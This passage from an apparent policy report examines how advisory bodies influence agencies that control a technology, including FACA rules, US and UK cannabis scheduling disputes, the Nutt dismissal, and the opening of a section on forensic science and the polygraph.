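# How expert advisory bodies influence policy when security agencies or companies control the technology

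## Advisory bodies, the agencies and companies they advise, and what counts as influence

An advisory body is a group of experts that a government or company asks for findings or recommendations that carry no legal force. These groups have many names, including committee, commission, council, panel and task force, and are an ordinary part of government. In the United States, they advise on childhood vaccines, cancer screening and the risk from asteroids (WPSU, *The U.S. relied on these science advisers*, 2026). Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 federal committees in the 2023 fiscal year (*The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, 2024).

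Advising an organisation that already controls the technology poses a particular difficulty. In this report, a controller is an agency or company that owns or operates a technology, or that decides how the rules on it apply. Examples include an intelligence service with a surveillance programme and a company that trains and sells AI models.

A security agency or company that controls a technology is an unusual client for expert advice. Its own staff hold most of the evidence on how the technology works and how often it fails, and secrecy law or commercial confidentiality often lets them decide who else may see it. They also run the technology day to day, so a recommendation usually changes nothing until they carry it out. The advice can also threaten the agency's mission or the company's revenue. By contrast, a legislature that commissions a study of bus fares can hire a second expert if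 it distrusts the first, and it loses little whatever the study finds.

Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar of how officials use research, described a milder form of the same problem in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 address to professional evaluators. She observed that the people inside a programme are seldom the main users of a study of it, because they are comfortable with things as they are. Those who do act on the findings tend to be higher up, at other sites, or considering a similar programme. She also thought that evidence has the most influence where many groups compete on roughly equal terms, or where important players have not yet taken a stand. A controller that keeps the final decision and already runs the programme fits neither description. Weiss had schools and welfare in mind rather than intelligence services, so applying her findings to controllers is an inference. Still,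 the obstacles she described ought to be worse when the programme's staff can also restrict access to the evidence.

### Kinds of advisory body

A body's name is a poor guide to its role. Some American "commissions" are regulators with legal powers, while some purely advisory groups are called boards. It helps more to know who appoints the members, who receives the report and how long the body lasts. The usual arrangements are set out below, though individual bodies depart from them.

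| Kind | Who appoints | Who receives the report | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission of the US Congress | Members of Congress, alone or with the executive | Congress, and usually the President too | Until it has answered its one question |
| Standing committee | Usually the head of the agency it advises | The agency head | Indefinitely, subject to renewal |
| Presidential council | The President | The President | Two years, unless the President renews it or a statute sets another term |
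| Investigation board | An agency head, a president or a legislature, often after a disaster | The appointing authority and, as a rule, the public | Until the inquiry ends; some countries also keep permanent boards |
| Company council | The company | Its executives or directors | As long as the company wants it |
| International panel | Governments, or an international organisation acting for them | Member governments | For the term of its mandate, which governments may renew |

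Congress has created more than 170 temporary commissions since 1989, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions* (2026). Some had less than six months to report, and others had three years or more. The Congressional Research Service notes that if a commission reports only to Congress or only to the President, the other is less likely to act on its findings. When an agency head appoints a standing committee's members and receives its advice, the committee has no built-in second audience, and a company council may have no audience outside the company.

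Staff matter as well. *Fixing the national security state*, a Cambridge doctoral dissertation, compares the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia with the Iraq Study Group, a panel on the Iraq war. It uses the 9/11 Commission, which employed 80 people full time, as a backdrop. The dissertation mainly distinguishes investigative commissions with a large, aggressive professional staff from advisory commissions without one. It argues that a commission earns credibility by finding and publicising the state's errors, rather than having it from the start because its members are eminent. Two detailed cases cannot establish a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible because finding errors requires people with time to read the files.

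### The stages of advice

Advice has to get through six stages before a controller acts on it: the question, the choice of members, access to evidence, the report, the controller's reply and implementation.

Whoever writes a panel's question can determine much of its answer. If an agency asks a panel how to make a programme more accurate, the panel has no brief to ask whether the programme should exist. Evaluators were once advised to study only what the manager had authority to change, and Weiss listed this among her profession's standard tips that had done little to increase its influence. The power to choose and remove members also matters. So does access, which is the body's ability to see the secret or proprietary evidence the controller relies on. Experts without access must trust the controller's own summary.

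When the members write their report, they must decide how much disagreement to show. Weiss thought consensus was a large part of a commission's appeal to politicians, because people from industry, unions, universities and government have already settled their differences and a politician can embrace the result without fearing much opposition. The agency or company that controls the technology then replies or stays silent. Officials sometimes accept a commission's conclusions but don't carry out its reforms. The Cambridge dissertation traced recommendations over several years and found that entrenched agencies resisted them and that partial success was the likely outcome.

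An advisory body can fail before it gives any advice. In 2025 the US government recruited fourteen people, among them physicians and a patient, to a committee on long COVID. It was dissolved by email a few months later, before its first meeting, WPSU reports. By contrast, the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), recommended tighter limits on fine particle pollution. The agency adopted stricter limits in 2024, its first update in more than a decade, according to NPR's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees* (2025). In January 2025 the agency's acting administrator dismissed the committee's members, who were just starting work on ozone.

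### Three uses of research

A controller can "use" advice in several senses. Scholars commonly distinguish instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use, a scheme that grew largely out of Weiss's work in the 1970s and condenses a longer list. AcaWiki's summary of her 1979 article, *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, gives seven meanings, including one in which research is simply part of the intellectual fashion of its time.

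An invented port authority that scans travellers' faces can illustrate all three uses.

- Instrumental use means acting directly on a finding. A panel reports that the scanners make more mistakes in poor light, and the authority installs better lamps the next month.
- Conceptual use means coming to see the problem differently. The authority shelves the panel's report, but officials elsewhere pick up its habit of counting travellers wrongly stopped instead of the percentage of correct scans. Six years later the transport ministry writes that measure into a new contract.
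- Symbolic use means citing research for a decision that rests on other grounds. The authority has already signed a ten-year contract when it convenes the panel, and its director quotes the one favourable paragraph at a public hearing.

When people ask whether anyone listened to the experts, most have instrumental use in mind. Weiss thought it uncommon and mostly confined to small, low-level decisions. She wrote in 1979 that a commissioned study can steer a decision only if the choice is well defined, officials have the authority to make it, the findings are clear and arrive in time, and no strong political interest opposes them. The last condition is usually not met in a dispute with a controller.

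Conceptual use, which Weiss also called enlightenment, seemed to her far more common. She suggested that decision makers might take five or ten years or more to respond to consistent evidence, a process she called "knowledge creep". She also recognised that bad generalisations spread in the same way as good ones.

Weiss defines symbolic use as use "to support a predetermined position", but Daviter (2015), in *The political use of knowledge in the policy process*, argues that officials and agencies also use expert knowledge to fight over who gets to decide. Suppose the panel's report persuades legislators that face scanning is a question of privacy more than of border security. The privacy regulator then has a claim to a decision that the port authority used to make. This may be the most important use of advice to a controller, since it can take the decision out of the controller's hands.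 However, Daviter's argument is theoretical, and it rests partly on Weiss's observation that ideas enter policy thinking most readily when they disturb few institutional interests, which is a reason for caution about enlightenment.

### Adoption and influence

Adoption means that the controller or the legislature does what an advisory body recommended. Influence means that the advice affected a decision. The two often occur together, but one can occur without the other.

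If the port authority had ordered the new lamps before the panel met, the panel's recommendation to install them would count as adopted even though it made no difference. Advisers can also build a good adoption record by asking only for what they expect the controller to grant. A rejected recommendation, meanwhile, can still change what the controller does. For example, the authority might refuse the panel's call to end face scanning, but quietly drop a plan to extend scanning to railway stations because its directors see how much support the panel's idea has attracted.

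Measuring influence therefore means comparing what the controller did with what it would have done without the advice, which nobody can observe. For example, the EPA set stricter particle limits after the committee recommended them. The agency's administrator, Michael Regan, had replaced the committee's members in 2021, citing deficiencies in the advisory process under the previous administration, so the same administration picked the advisers and took their advice. It may have learned from them, or it may have wanted tighter limits all along and chosen people likely to agree. Neither the order of events nor a count of adopted recommendations can distinguish these explanations.

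In *The influence of advisory commissions on policy debates*, Christensen and Hesstvedt counted citations to the reports of nearly 1,600 Norwegian commissions from 1972 to 2017 and found that commissions with more academics were cited more. Citations capture some of the slow conceptual influence that counts of adopted recommendations miss. But they are a weaker measure of influence on decisions, since a minister may cite a report to reject it or to justify a choice already made.

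### The Federal Advisory Committee Act

American law on advisory bodies mostly regulates how they work and lets officials decide what to do with their advice. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, after members grew worried that advisory committees were multiplying without consistent rules or public scrutiny. A Senate committee warned that advisers working unobserved could push federal decisions against the public interest.

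The Act covers groups that the President or an agency sets up, or "utilizes", to obtain advice, if at least one member is not a regular federal employee. The U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022) requires membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented, with safeguards against undue influence by the appointing authority or special interests. It also allows the public to attend meetings and submit statements. Each committee must keep detailed minutes and make its working papers available for inspection, subject to the exceptions in freedom of information law. The agency must give seven days' notice of meetings, according to eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025). The notice period was 15 days until the General Services Administration's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025) rewrote the rules in December 2025.

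An agency head can close a meeting to protect trade secrets, among other grounds, but must give the reasons in writing. The agency also controls meetings through a federal officer, who must call or approve each one, must attend it, and may adjourn it whenever the officer thinks the public interest requires. Unless a statute or the President provides otherwise, whoever appointed the members can dismiss them at any time, and a committee expires after two years unless renewed. The Act does not entitle members to see an agency's secret evidence.

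The exemptions matter a good deal for security agencies. The Act does not apply to committees that advise the Central Intelligence Agency or the Federal Reserve, or to groups made up wholly of federal employees. The Director of National Intelligence can exempt committees that advise that office by determining that national security prevents them from complying. Committees of the National Academy of Sciences are also exempt, but an agency may use their advice only if it did not manage or control them and the academy followed separate rules on appointments and openness. The regulations also exclude most subcommittees that report only to a parent committee, meetings at which experts give individual rather than collective advice, and committees that a non-federal body creates and the executive branch does not control. The Act therefore does not normally cover a council that a company sets up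 for its own purposes.

FACA gives committees little protection against abolition. The Trump administration eliminated about 160 of them in 2025, almost a third against the recommendation of the agencies that oversaw them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Axes Expert Panels at Historic Clip, Defying Agency Advice*. Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed* reports that the health department alone disbanded 77, compared with two in the 2024 fiscal year. The White House described the dissolved committees as "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective". Congress did write into the Act that there should be as few committees as necessary and that those no longer serving their purpose should end.

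### Advisers advise, officials decide

Congress declared in the same Act that committees should be "advisory only" and that officials should decide the matters committees consider. The democratic argument for this is serious. Voters did not choose the experts and cannot remove them. A panel may not resemble the public its advice would affect, and its members have their own interests and biases. An official, at least in principle, answers to a president or minister, a legislature, the courts and eventually an electorate.

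Officials also have to settle questions that evidence alone cannot. A panel may establish how often a scanner misidentifies people but be unable to say how many wrongful stops are acceptable to intercept one smuggler. Weiss similarly pointed out that however good an evaluation is, the decision maker still has to consider cost, practicality and who will oppose the change. An official who reads a recommendation carefully and rejects it for such reasons has done their job, and the rejection does not prove that the advice was bad or that the system failed.

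Legislators can choose to limit their own discretion by giving advice more weight than usual. On five occasions, Congress had a commission draw up a list of military bases to close and considered the list under special fast-track procedures. It did this because members all saw the need for closures, but each would have fought to save the base in their own district.

The argument relies on accountability, so it is weaker where accountability is missing. Voters cannot judge a refusal based on evidence they are not allowed to see, and company executives do not answer to voters. A public explanation would partly fix this, but FACA requires one only for committees that advise the President. Within a year of such a committee's public report, the President or a delegate must tell Congress what action they propose or why they will not act. Stuessy and Marchsteiner found no similar statutory duty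 for other committees, so under FACA an agency head need not respond to those committees' reports.

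## When the enforcement agency keeps the final decision: drug control

Drug control has one of the longest records of experts giving governments much the same advice while enforcement authorities kept their position. Since the 1940s, official inquiries in the United States and Britain have repeatedly found cannabis less dangerous than its legal status implied, and most have recommended lighter penalties or medical use. Governments rejected most of these recommendations. Secrecy explains little of this, because nearly all the evidence on cannabis is public. Drug control is therefore a good case for studying the effect of legal authority on its own, where advisers could see the evidence but somebody else made the decision.

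In the United States, the attorney general decides how drugs are legally classified, but delegates most of the work to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a police agency within the Justice Department. In Britain, the Home Secretary, the minister in charge of policing, makes the decision, but needs Parliament's approval to change a drug's legal class.

### Four inquiries into cannabis

Congress effectively banned marijuana in 1937, after Harry Anslinger, the head of the Federal Bureau of Narcotics, told legislators that it drove users to violent crime. Fiorello La Guardia, the mayor of New York, wanted to know whether this was true in his city, and the New York Academy of Medicine formed a committee to find out. Police officers observed smokers around the city, while doctors gave the drug to volunteers, most of them prisoners, and tested them in hospital. The committee reported in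 *The Marihuana Problem in the City of New York* (1944) that marijuana did not cause addiction in the medical sense, did not lead users on to heroin or cocaine, and was not a determining factor in major crimes. Its job was to find facts, and it did not ask for repeal of the law. Anslinger condemned the study, and in 1945 the editors of the American Medical Association's journal called it unscientific and urged officials to disregard it. The mayor had no power over federal law, which did not change.

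Britain's inquiry began in 1967, when a subcommittee of the government's Advisory Committee on Drug Dependence took up cannabis and LSD. Barbara Wootton, a social scientist and magistrate, chaired it. The Wootton Report, which the subcommittee finished in 1968, endorsed the La Guardia committee's view that long-term cannabis use in moderate doses was not harmful. It recommended that the law treat cannabis separately from heroin and that people caught with a small amount should not normally go to prison, but it did not propose legalisation. James Callaghan, the Home Secretary, told the House of Commons in January 1969 that a pro-cannabis lobby had had too much influence on the subcommittee. He refused to cut the penalties and said he was glad to help halt a "tide of permissiveness".

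After the rejection, Callaghan introduced a bill in 1970 that put cannabis in a lower class than heroin, and a version of it became the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971. The act cut the maximum sentence for possessing cannabis from ten years to five, though it raised the maximum for supply. Wootton's advice may therefore have influenced the law even though it had been publicly refused.

In the United States, Congress put marijuana in the strictest category of its new drug law in 1970 and created a commission to study it. President Richard Nixon appointed nine of the thirteen members, including the chairman, Raymond Shafer, a former Republican governor of Pennsylvania. The other four were members of Congress. The Shafer Commission had to examine how many people used marijuana, what it did to them and whether the laws worked. It found little proven danger from occasional use, though it still thought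 the government should discourage use. *Marihuana: A Signal of Misunderstanding* (1972) recommended that possession for personal use should no longer be an offence, while growing and selling the drug for profit should remain crimes.

Nixon had announced in May 1971, ten months before the report, that he would not follow a recommendation to legalise. White House recordings captured him warning Shafer that the commission would look bad if it went against what Congress and the country felt. He rejected the report within days of its release, arguing that criminal justice could not work if something was half legal and half illegal. The commission reported to both Congress and the President, which should have helped, but neither acted. Between 1973 and 1978, eleven states dropped jail terms for possessing small amounts. They may have been following the commission's advice, or responding to the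 same change in attitudes that had produced the commission.

The last of the four was a legal hearing. In 1972 a campaign group, the National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws (NORML), petitioned the government to move marijuana to a category that allows medical prescription. After years of litigation the case reached Francis Young, the DEA's chief administrative law judge, who heard evidence within the agency and sent its head a recommendation. In September 1988 Young ruled that marijuana had a "currently accepted medical use" because a significant minority of doctors accepted it for nausea caused by chemotherapy and for muscle spasms. John Lawn, the DEA's administrator, overruled him at the end of 1989, saying Young had relied on anecdotes from patients and doctors when he should have demanded controlled trials.

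An appeals court sent the case back because some of the DEA's criteria seemed impossible to meet. In 1992 the agency responded with a five-part test that required known and reproducible chemistry, adequate safety studies, well-controlled trials of effectiveness, acceptance by qualified experts, and widely available evidence. The court upheld this test in 1994, twenty-two years after the petition. Lawn's objection was reasonable, since doctors have often believed in treatments that later failed in trials. But marijuana's legal status, and the DEA controls that came with it, made the required trials hard to run.

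These four bodies did not independently confirm one another's findings, because Wootton's group relied on La Guardia's and the bodies answered different questions. Later research has also linked heavy use, especially of stronger cannabis, to dependence and psychosis. The advisers agreed only that the punishments were out of proportion to the harm.

### How the United States schedules a drug

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, such as heroin and LSD. Schedule III includes ketamine and anabolic steroids, which doctors can prescribe. Section 811 of Title 21 of the U.S. Code sets the procedure for adding a drug to a schedule, removing it or moving it to another.

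1. The DEA, the health department or an outside petitioner starts the process, and the DEA gathers data.
2. The DEA asks the health department for a scientific and medical evaluation. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) do most of this work. The statute lists eight factors, among them the drug's potential for abuse, its pharmacology, the pattern of abuse, the risk to public health and the likelihood of dependence.
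3. The department returns its evaluation and recommends a schedule.
4. The DEA decides whether the evidence justifies a change and, if so, publishes a proposed rule. Interested persons can request a hearing.
5. An administrative law judge hears the evidence and makes a recommendation. The DEA's administrator then decides, and anyone the decision harms can go to court.

The health department's recommendations are "binding on the Attorney General as to such scientific and medical matters", and if it recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the attorney general may not control it. Its advice on which schedule to use is not binding in the same way, because that choice also depends on matters such as trafficking, which the police know more about. The statute leaves unclear who decides what "currently accepted medical use" means. It could be a medical finding, which would belong to the health department,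 or a legal standard, which the DEA could define for itself, as it did for three decades.

The process can stall at nearly every step because the health department has only to answer within a "reasonable time", and the DEA has no general deadline for acting on the answer, holding a hearing or issuing a final rule. In 2015, Congress set a deadline for new medicines. When the FDA approves one that needs scheduling, the DEA has 90 days to issue an interim rule.

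In ordinary cases the DEA and the health department agree. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 208 substances on which the DEA took scheduling action between 2020 and 2025. The law required a health department evaluation for 95 of them. High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork* reports that the DEA had reached final decisions on 84 of those by the end of 2025 and had aligned with the department on all 84. An agency whose mission is to control drugs has little reason to resist advice to control them, so this agreement is weak evidence of how much influence the health department has when it wants a drug controlled less.

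The marijuana record is also more mixed than the Young case suggests. The DEA rejected later petitions to reschedule the drug in 2001, 2011 and 2016, and each time the health department, its official scientific adviser, had advised keeping marijuana in Schedule I.

### Marijuana's long road to Schedule III

President Joe Biden asked for a review in October 2022, and in August 2023 the health department changed its advice and recommended moving marijuana to Schedule III. Instead of relying on the DEA's five-part test, it asked whether licensed practitioners had widespread experience with the drug under state medical programmes, and whether some credible science supported at least one of its uses. This was much closer to Young's approach than to Lawn's.

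The change in standard may have mattered more than any new evidence. *DEA Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing Closes With Government Not Meeting Its Burden* (2026), a press release from MMJ International Holdings, claims that the new test came from outside the FDA's scientific staff about ten months into the review. It also cites testimony by the head of the FDA's controlled substance staff that marijuana "would not have passed" the older test. MMJ is developing cannabinoid medicines and suing over the government's 2026 order, so its account of the testimony should be treated with caution. If that account is accurate, someone above the scientists changed the result by changing the test.

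The dispute over who defines medical use then went to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which settles legal questions inside the executive branch. In April 2024 the office concluded that the DEA's test was too narrow under the law and that the health department's approach was sufficient. It also concluded that the DEA had to give the department's scientific findings significant deference even after a rulemaking began. Attorney General Merrick Garland signed the proposed rule the following month, although the DEA's administrator normally signs such documents.

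The DEA still ran the hearing. In January 2025 its judge paused the proceedings after supporters of the change accused the agency of favouring the opponents. Their appeal went to the head of the DEA, and nothing more happened for most of the year. *A Public Hearing Got Stayed for a Year While Nobody Could Agree* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) describes the delay as part of a process that began with the 2022 request.

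On 18 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to finish moving marijuana to Schedule III. By then the health department's recommendation was more than two years old. At the signing, Trump mentioned a friend who had visited him more than once and added, "that's what he asked me to do", according to the White House transcript quoted in MMJ International Holdings' *Kennedy's Own Words Raise Questions About DOJ's Marijuana Rescheduling Order* (2026). Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, called the evidence "anecdotal" and said the change would finally allow proper studies. The department's 2023 evaluation does not seem to have prompted Trump to act, but it gave him a legal basis for something he wanted to do.

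In April 2026 the Justice Department moved FDA-approved marijuana products and marijuana under a state medical licence to Schedule III at once. All other marijuana, including marijuana that states license for recreational use, stayed in Schedule I (National Law Review, *Marijuana*, 2026). The department used a provision of section 811 that lets the attorney general choose the schedule "he deems most appropriate" to meet treaty obligations. *DOJ's April 2026 Cannabis Order* (Mondaq, 2026) interprets this provision to mean that the acting attorney general did not have to seek or follow the health department's recommendation, though he chose to align with it. Advice that looked binding was therefore optional under the treaty provision, and a later attorney general could use the same provision to ignore it.

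Opponents have challenged the order in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed* (Reisman, 2026) reports that in November they argued the process was unlawful and asked the court to reverse the order. They can cite *NORML v. DEA* (1977), in which the same court held that the treaty did not excuse the government from getting the health department's evaluation of a marijuana petition. The two sides have proposed a timetable with final briefs due in February 2027, according to Legal 500's *The Week In Weed* (2026). Meanwhile the order is in force, and FDA Law Blog (2026) reports that the DEA has issued its first registrations, to more than 900 medical dispensaries.

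All other marijuana went through a new hearing, which ended on 15 July 2026 after 11 days of testimony and produced a 2,533-page transcript, according to MJBizDaily's *Marijuana rescheduling decision nears as DEA publishes hearing transcript* (2026). The DEA was now defending the move to Schedule III. It admitted seven outside parties, and High Times reports that all seven opposed the change. The agency told at least some supporters that they did not qualify because the rule would not harm them. That follows the wording of the regulations, but it left the DEA, which had a history of resisting rescheduling, as the only party arguing for the change.

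The GAO audit then delayed the case again. Besides the 84 matching decisions, the auditors found that neither the DEA nor the FDA had comprehensive written procedures for evaluating drugs. They reached no conclusion about marijuana, but three of the opponents argued that an evaluation is only as good as the process behind it, and on 29 September Derek Julius, the presiding judge, paused the case. He later admitted the audit into the record but refused to reopen the hearing. Both sides had filed their final arguments by 6 November (Angell, 2026, *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing*), but Julius had not announced a recommendation by late November. Once he does, the parties can object, the DEA's administrator must review the case, and the losers can sue, according to National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026).

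### Britain's duty to consult

British law requires ministers to ask for advice on drugs but leaves them free to reject it. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 created the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, a standing committee of experts. The Act puts drugs in Class A, B or C, and a drug's class determines the maximum penalties. Separate regulations determine whether doctors can use it. Ministers must consult the council before asking Parliament to change a drug's class. The council can also give unrequested advice, including advice to change the law.

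Ministers at first followed the council's advice on cannabis. In 2002 it recommended moving the drug from Class B to Class C, and the government did so in 2004. In 2007 a new prime minister, Gordon Brown, wanted the decision reconsidered, and his Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, asked the council for another review. The council reported in May 2008 that there was a probable but weak causal link between cannabis and psychotic illness, and most members wanted the drug to stay in Class C. Smith announced the same day that she would move it back to Class B. She cited the spread of stronger strains with uncertain long-term effects and said she preferred to err on the side of caution. The change took effect in January 2009 and raised the maximum sentence for possession from two years to five.

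The council reported on ecstasy a few weeks later. It found that the drug could kill but was considerably less harmful than heroin or crack cocaine, which were also in Class A, and recommended moving it to Class B. The Home Office refused immediately, arguing that ecstasy killed unpredictably and that no dose was safe.

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council at the time. He had already annoyed Smith with a journal article comparing the risks of ecstasy with those of horse riding. In October 2009 the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a research charity, published a lecture in which he ranked alcohol and tobacco as more harmful than cannabis, LSD and ecstasy, and criticised the government's decision on cannabis. The next day Alan Johnson, who had succeeded Smith, asked him to resign. Johnson wrote that he could not have "public confusion between scientific advice and policy"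 and had lost confidence in Nutt as an adviser. He later added that nobody could both advise the government and campaign against its policy.

Nutt answered that he had spoken as an academic about the evidence on harm. He argued that if scientists could not discuss what their evidence meant for policy, the government would lose a major source of considered advice. Both men had a point. A chairman who attacks ministers' decisions makes it easier for them to dismiss his committee as partisan. But the classes are supposed to reflect harm, so it is hard to explain the evidence honestly without implying that some drugs are in the wrong class. Five more members resigned within a fortnight.

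Sir David Omand, a former head of the Home Office's civil service, reviewed whether the council was doing its job and giving value for money, and supported keeping it. In 2011 the Home Office and the council agreed a working protocol that recognised the council's independence. The protocol did not make the council's advice more binding, and ministers still chose the members.

In *The politics of being an 'expert'* (2021), Alex Stevens, a criminologist who joined the council in 2014, describes two blocked appointments. The selection panel had judged Niamh Eastwood, a lawyer who ran a drugs charity, and Graham Parsons, a pharmacist, suitable, but the Home Office turned them down after vetting found tweets in which they criticised ministers. The two learned this only by requesting their own files under data protection law. Officials had also collected applicants' views on Brexit and on the wrongful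 deportation of British citizens from the Caribbean. Stevens resigned in 2019 when he could not get an assurance that the vetting would stop. He acknowledges that he was a participant with a grievance, but the disclosed files support the central facts.

The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *Ten years of 'independence' in drug policy advice* says that the council rarely commented on the overall legal framework, although the Act allows it to, perhaps because members feared looking like campaigners. If so, Nutt's dismissal may have narrowed the advice that later ministers received.

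When the council did question the framework, it did so in private. In December 2016 it recommended repealing the offence of possessing drugs for personal use, as VICE later revealed. The council had noticed an inconsistency between the 1971 Act, which punished possession of older drugs, and the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which banned the supply of "legal highs" but did not generally make possessing them a crime. The Home Office did not adopt the recommendation, arguing that decriminalisation would not eliminate the crime surrounding the illicit trade or address the harm done by addiction. It also refused a request to publish the advice. The information regulator upheld the refusal because policy was still under discussion, even though the government said publicly that it had no plans to decriminalise.

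The Home Office was not solely responsible for the secrecy. It said that nobody had commissioned the advice and that the council's chair had intended a private exchange of views on a very controversial topic. Confidentiality may have let members speak frankly, but it also prevented Parliament and the public from pressing ministers to answer.

A similar proposal was made publicly in 2025, when the London Drugs Commission recommended moving cannabis from the 1971 Act to the 2016 Act. This would let police pursue growers and dealers without penalising possession. The commission rejected full legalisation, partly because other countries' experience suggested that it did not eliminate the black market. Berridge (2025), a deputy chair of the commission, writes in *History, Policy and the Cannabis Conundrum* that the mayor, who had set up the inquiry, supported the proposal but central government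 did not. Like La Guardia eighty years earlier, the mayor had no power over the law.

### Advice that ministers accepted

The council has also had successes, though they are less well known than its failures. In 2012 it recommended making naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, more widely available. In 2015 the government let drug treatment services supply it without a prescription, and Stevens credits the council's report with enabling this change. He also notes that the council's 2016 advice to invest in medical heroin for people whom methadone does not help had led to action in Glasgow and Middlesbrough by 2019.

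The table lists some of the council's main recommendations. Because it is a selection, the counts of accepted and refused recommendations mean little, but the kinds of advice in each group are informative.

| The council's advice | What the government did |
|---|---|
| 2002: move cannabis from Class B to Class C | Moved it in 2004 |
| 2008: keep cannabis in Class C | Moved it back to Class B in 2009 |
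| 2009: move ecstasy from Class A to Class B | Kept it in Class A |
| 2010: ban mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant | Banned it within weeks |
| 2012: make naloxone more widely available | Relaxed the supply rules in 2015 |
| 2013: leave khat, a mildly stimulating leaf, legal | Banned it in 2014 |
| 2016: maintain investment in opioid substitution treatment | Accepted the advice, but oversaw large cuts to treatment funding |
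| 2016: repeal the offence of possession | Kept the offence |
| 2018: allow medical use of cannabis-based products | Allowed it the same year |
| 2023: keep nitrous oxide out of the 1971 Act | Made it a Class C drug the same year |

Ministers readily accepted advice to ban a drug or to give doctors a new treatment, but they usually refused when the council wanted lighter punishment or no ban. The main exception is the 2004 cannabis decision, which lasted five years. Ministers also formally accepted the recommendation on opioid treatment but did not implement it. Stevens regarded it as perhaps the most important of the unimplemented recommendations, and drug deaths continued to rise.

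### Values, treaties, elections and legal authority

Ministers and experts may have weighed the same facts differently. Smith's decision on cannabis fits this explanation best. She could accept that the link with psychosis was weak and still think a small risk to many teenagers justified a stricter law. Despite his criticism, Stevens accepts that ministers have a democratic and legal right to ignore the council.

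This explanation fits other cases less well. Anslinger attacked the La Guardia study as bad science, and Lawn disputed what should count as evidence. Neither said that he accepted the findings and disagreed only about values. Nutt pointed out that governments were also selective in their caution, since the same governments allowed the sale of alcohol and tobacco. They could defend that difference by citing custom or the problems caused by banning something so many people enjoy, but then they would no longer be regulating drugs according to how harmful they are.

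Treaties have imposed some limits. The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 requires governments to restrict cannabis to medical and scientific purposes. In 2018, when the FDA approved a medicine made from cannabidiol, a non-intoxicating compound in cannabis, the health department recommended Schedule V, the least strict. It asked for that recommendation to be revisited if the treaties stopped requiring control. Yet between 2016 and 2026 American officials read the convention in very different ways, though its text did not change. In 2016 the DEA maintained that the convention ruled out any schedule below II for marijuana. In 2024 the Office of Legal Counsel decided that Schedule III would satisfy the convention if the DEA added regulations, and in 2026 the Justice Department relied on the convention to loosen control without the usual procedure. Treaties do not explain the British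 refusals on cannabis and ecstasy either, because they do not determine which of Britain's three classes a drug belongs in.

Electoral politics accounts for more of the timing. Nixon rejected the Shafer Commission's advice before the commission had produced its findings, and Brown had made his preference on cannabis clear before the council reported. Rutter (2012), in *Lessons on policy governance*, found that parliamentarians regarded drug policy as a "settled matter", closed to new evidence, and that most politicians preferred not to lead on it. She contrasted this with the Turner Commission on pensions, whose three members had the confidence of business, the unions and academia. They published and debated the evidence before proposing any policy, and repeated public discussion made a higher pension age, once unthinkable to officials, seem ordinary. Drug advisers have rarely had similar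 political backing.

Politics has also helped the advisers. In June 2018 the British press covered the cases of two boys with severe epilepsy whose families could not legally obtain cannabis medicines. The government sought the council's advice, received it in July and changed the rules by November. American politicians loosened marijuana laws after public opinion shifted. Gallup found 12 per cent support for legalising marijuana in 1969 and about 70 per cent in 2023, and by 2026 forty states had legalised medical use. This explanation is difficult to prove because politicians' motives are hard to document, although Nixon's recordings are an unusual exception.

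Legal authority explains how a refusal stays in force and how long a change takes. If Young's ruling had been binding, doctors might have been able to prescribe marijuana from the late 1980s. Since 2022 two presidents from opposing parties have backed a review or a move to a lower schedule, the health department has recommended the move, and most voters favour going further. Yet in late November 2026 recreational marijuana was still in Schedule I, waiting for a recommendation from a DEA judge that the DEA's administrator would be free to reject. Legal authority cannot explain why British ministers accepted advice on naloxone but rejected it on ecstasy, since they were free to refuse both. Nor was an enforcement agency always the obstacle, since Congress could have adopted Shafer's recommendations without anyone's permission.

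## When agencies judge their own techniques: forensic science and the polygraph

Francis Young accepted doctors' experience as evidence that marijuana worked as a medicine, but the DEA's administrator overruled him and asked for controlled trials. When the disputed technique belongs to a law enforcement or security agency, the agency is usually the side that relies on experience. Outside scientists ask how often the technique gives a wrong answer in tests where the right answer is known, and the agency replies that its examiners have used it successfully for decades.

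Experience is weaker evidence of skill for forensic and polygraph examiners than for surgeons, because examiners rarely get feedback as clear as whether the patient lived. The Center for Inquiry (2005), which promotes scientific scepticism, describes a polygrapher who told Minnesota legislators in 1975 that he had given more than 20,000 tests and had "never been shown to have made a mistake". That may have been literally true, because investigators tend to use the polygraph when other evidence is weak. If he cleared a thief or accused an honest clerk, probably nobody ever found out. A conviction doesn't confirm a forensic examiner's conclusion either, because the examiner's testimony helped to produce it.

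For decades, FBI examiners compared hairs under a microscope and told juries how strongly the hairs linked a defendant to a crime. DNA tests later cleared several of the people convicted, and the FBI reviewed its old cases. In 2015 it acknowledged that at least 90 per cent of the trial transcripts it had analysed contained erroneous statements by its examiners.

### The 2009 report on forensic science

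In 2005, Congress asked for an outside study of forensic science and appropriated $1.5 million for it, according to *Setback in independent review of forensics*. The work went to the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, the private scientific bodies that advise the US government. Its committee of scientists, lawyers and forensic practitioners used Justice Department funds to produce *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009).

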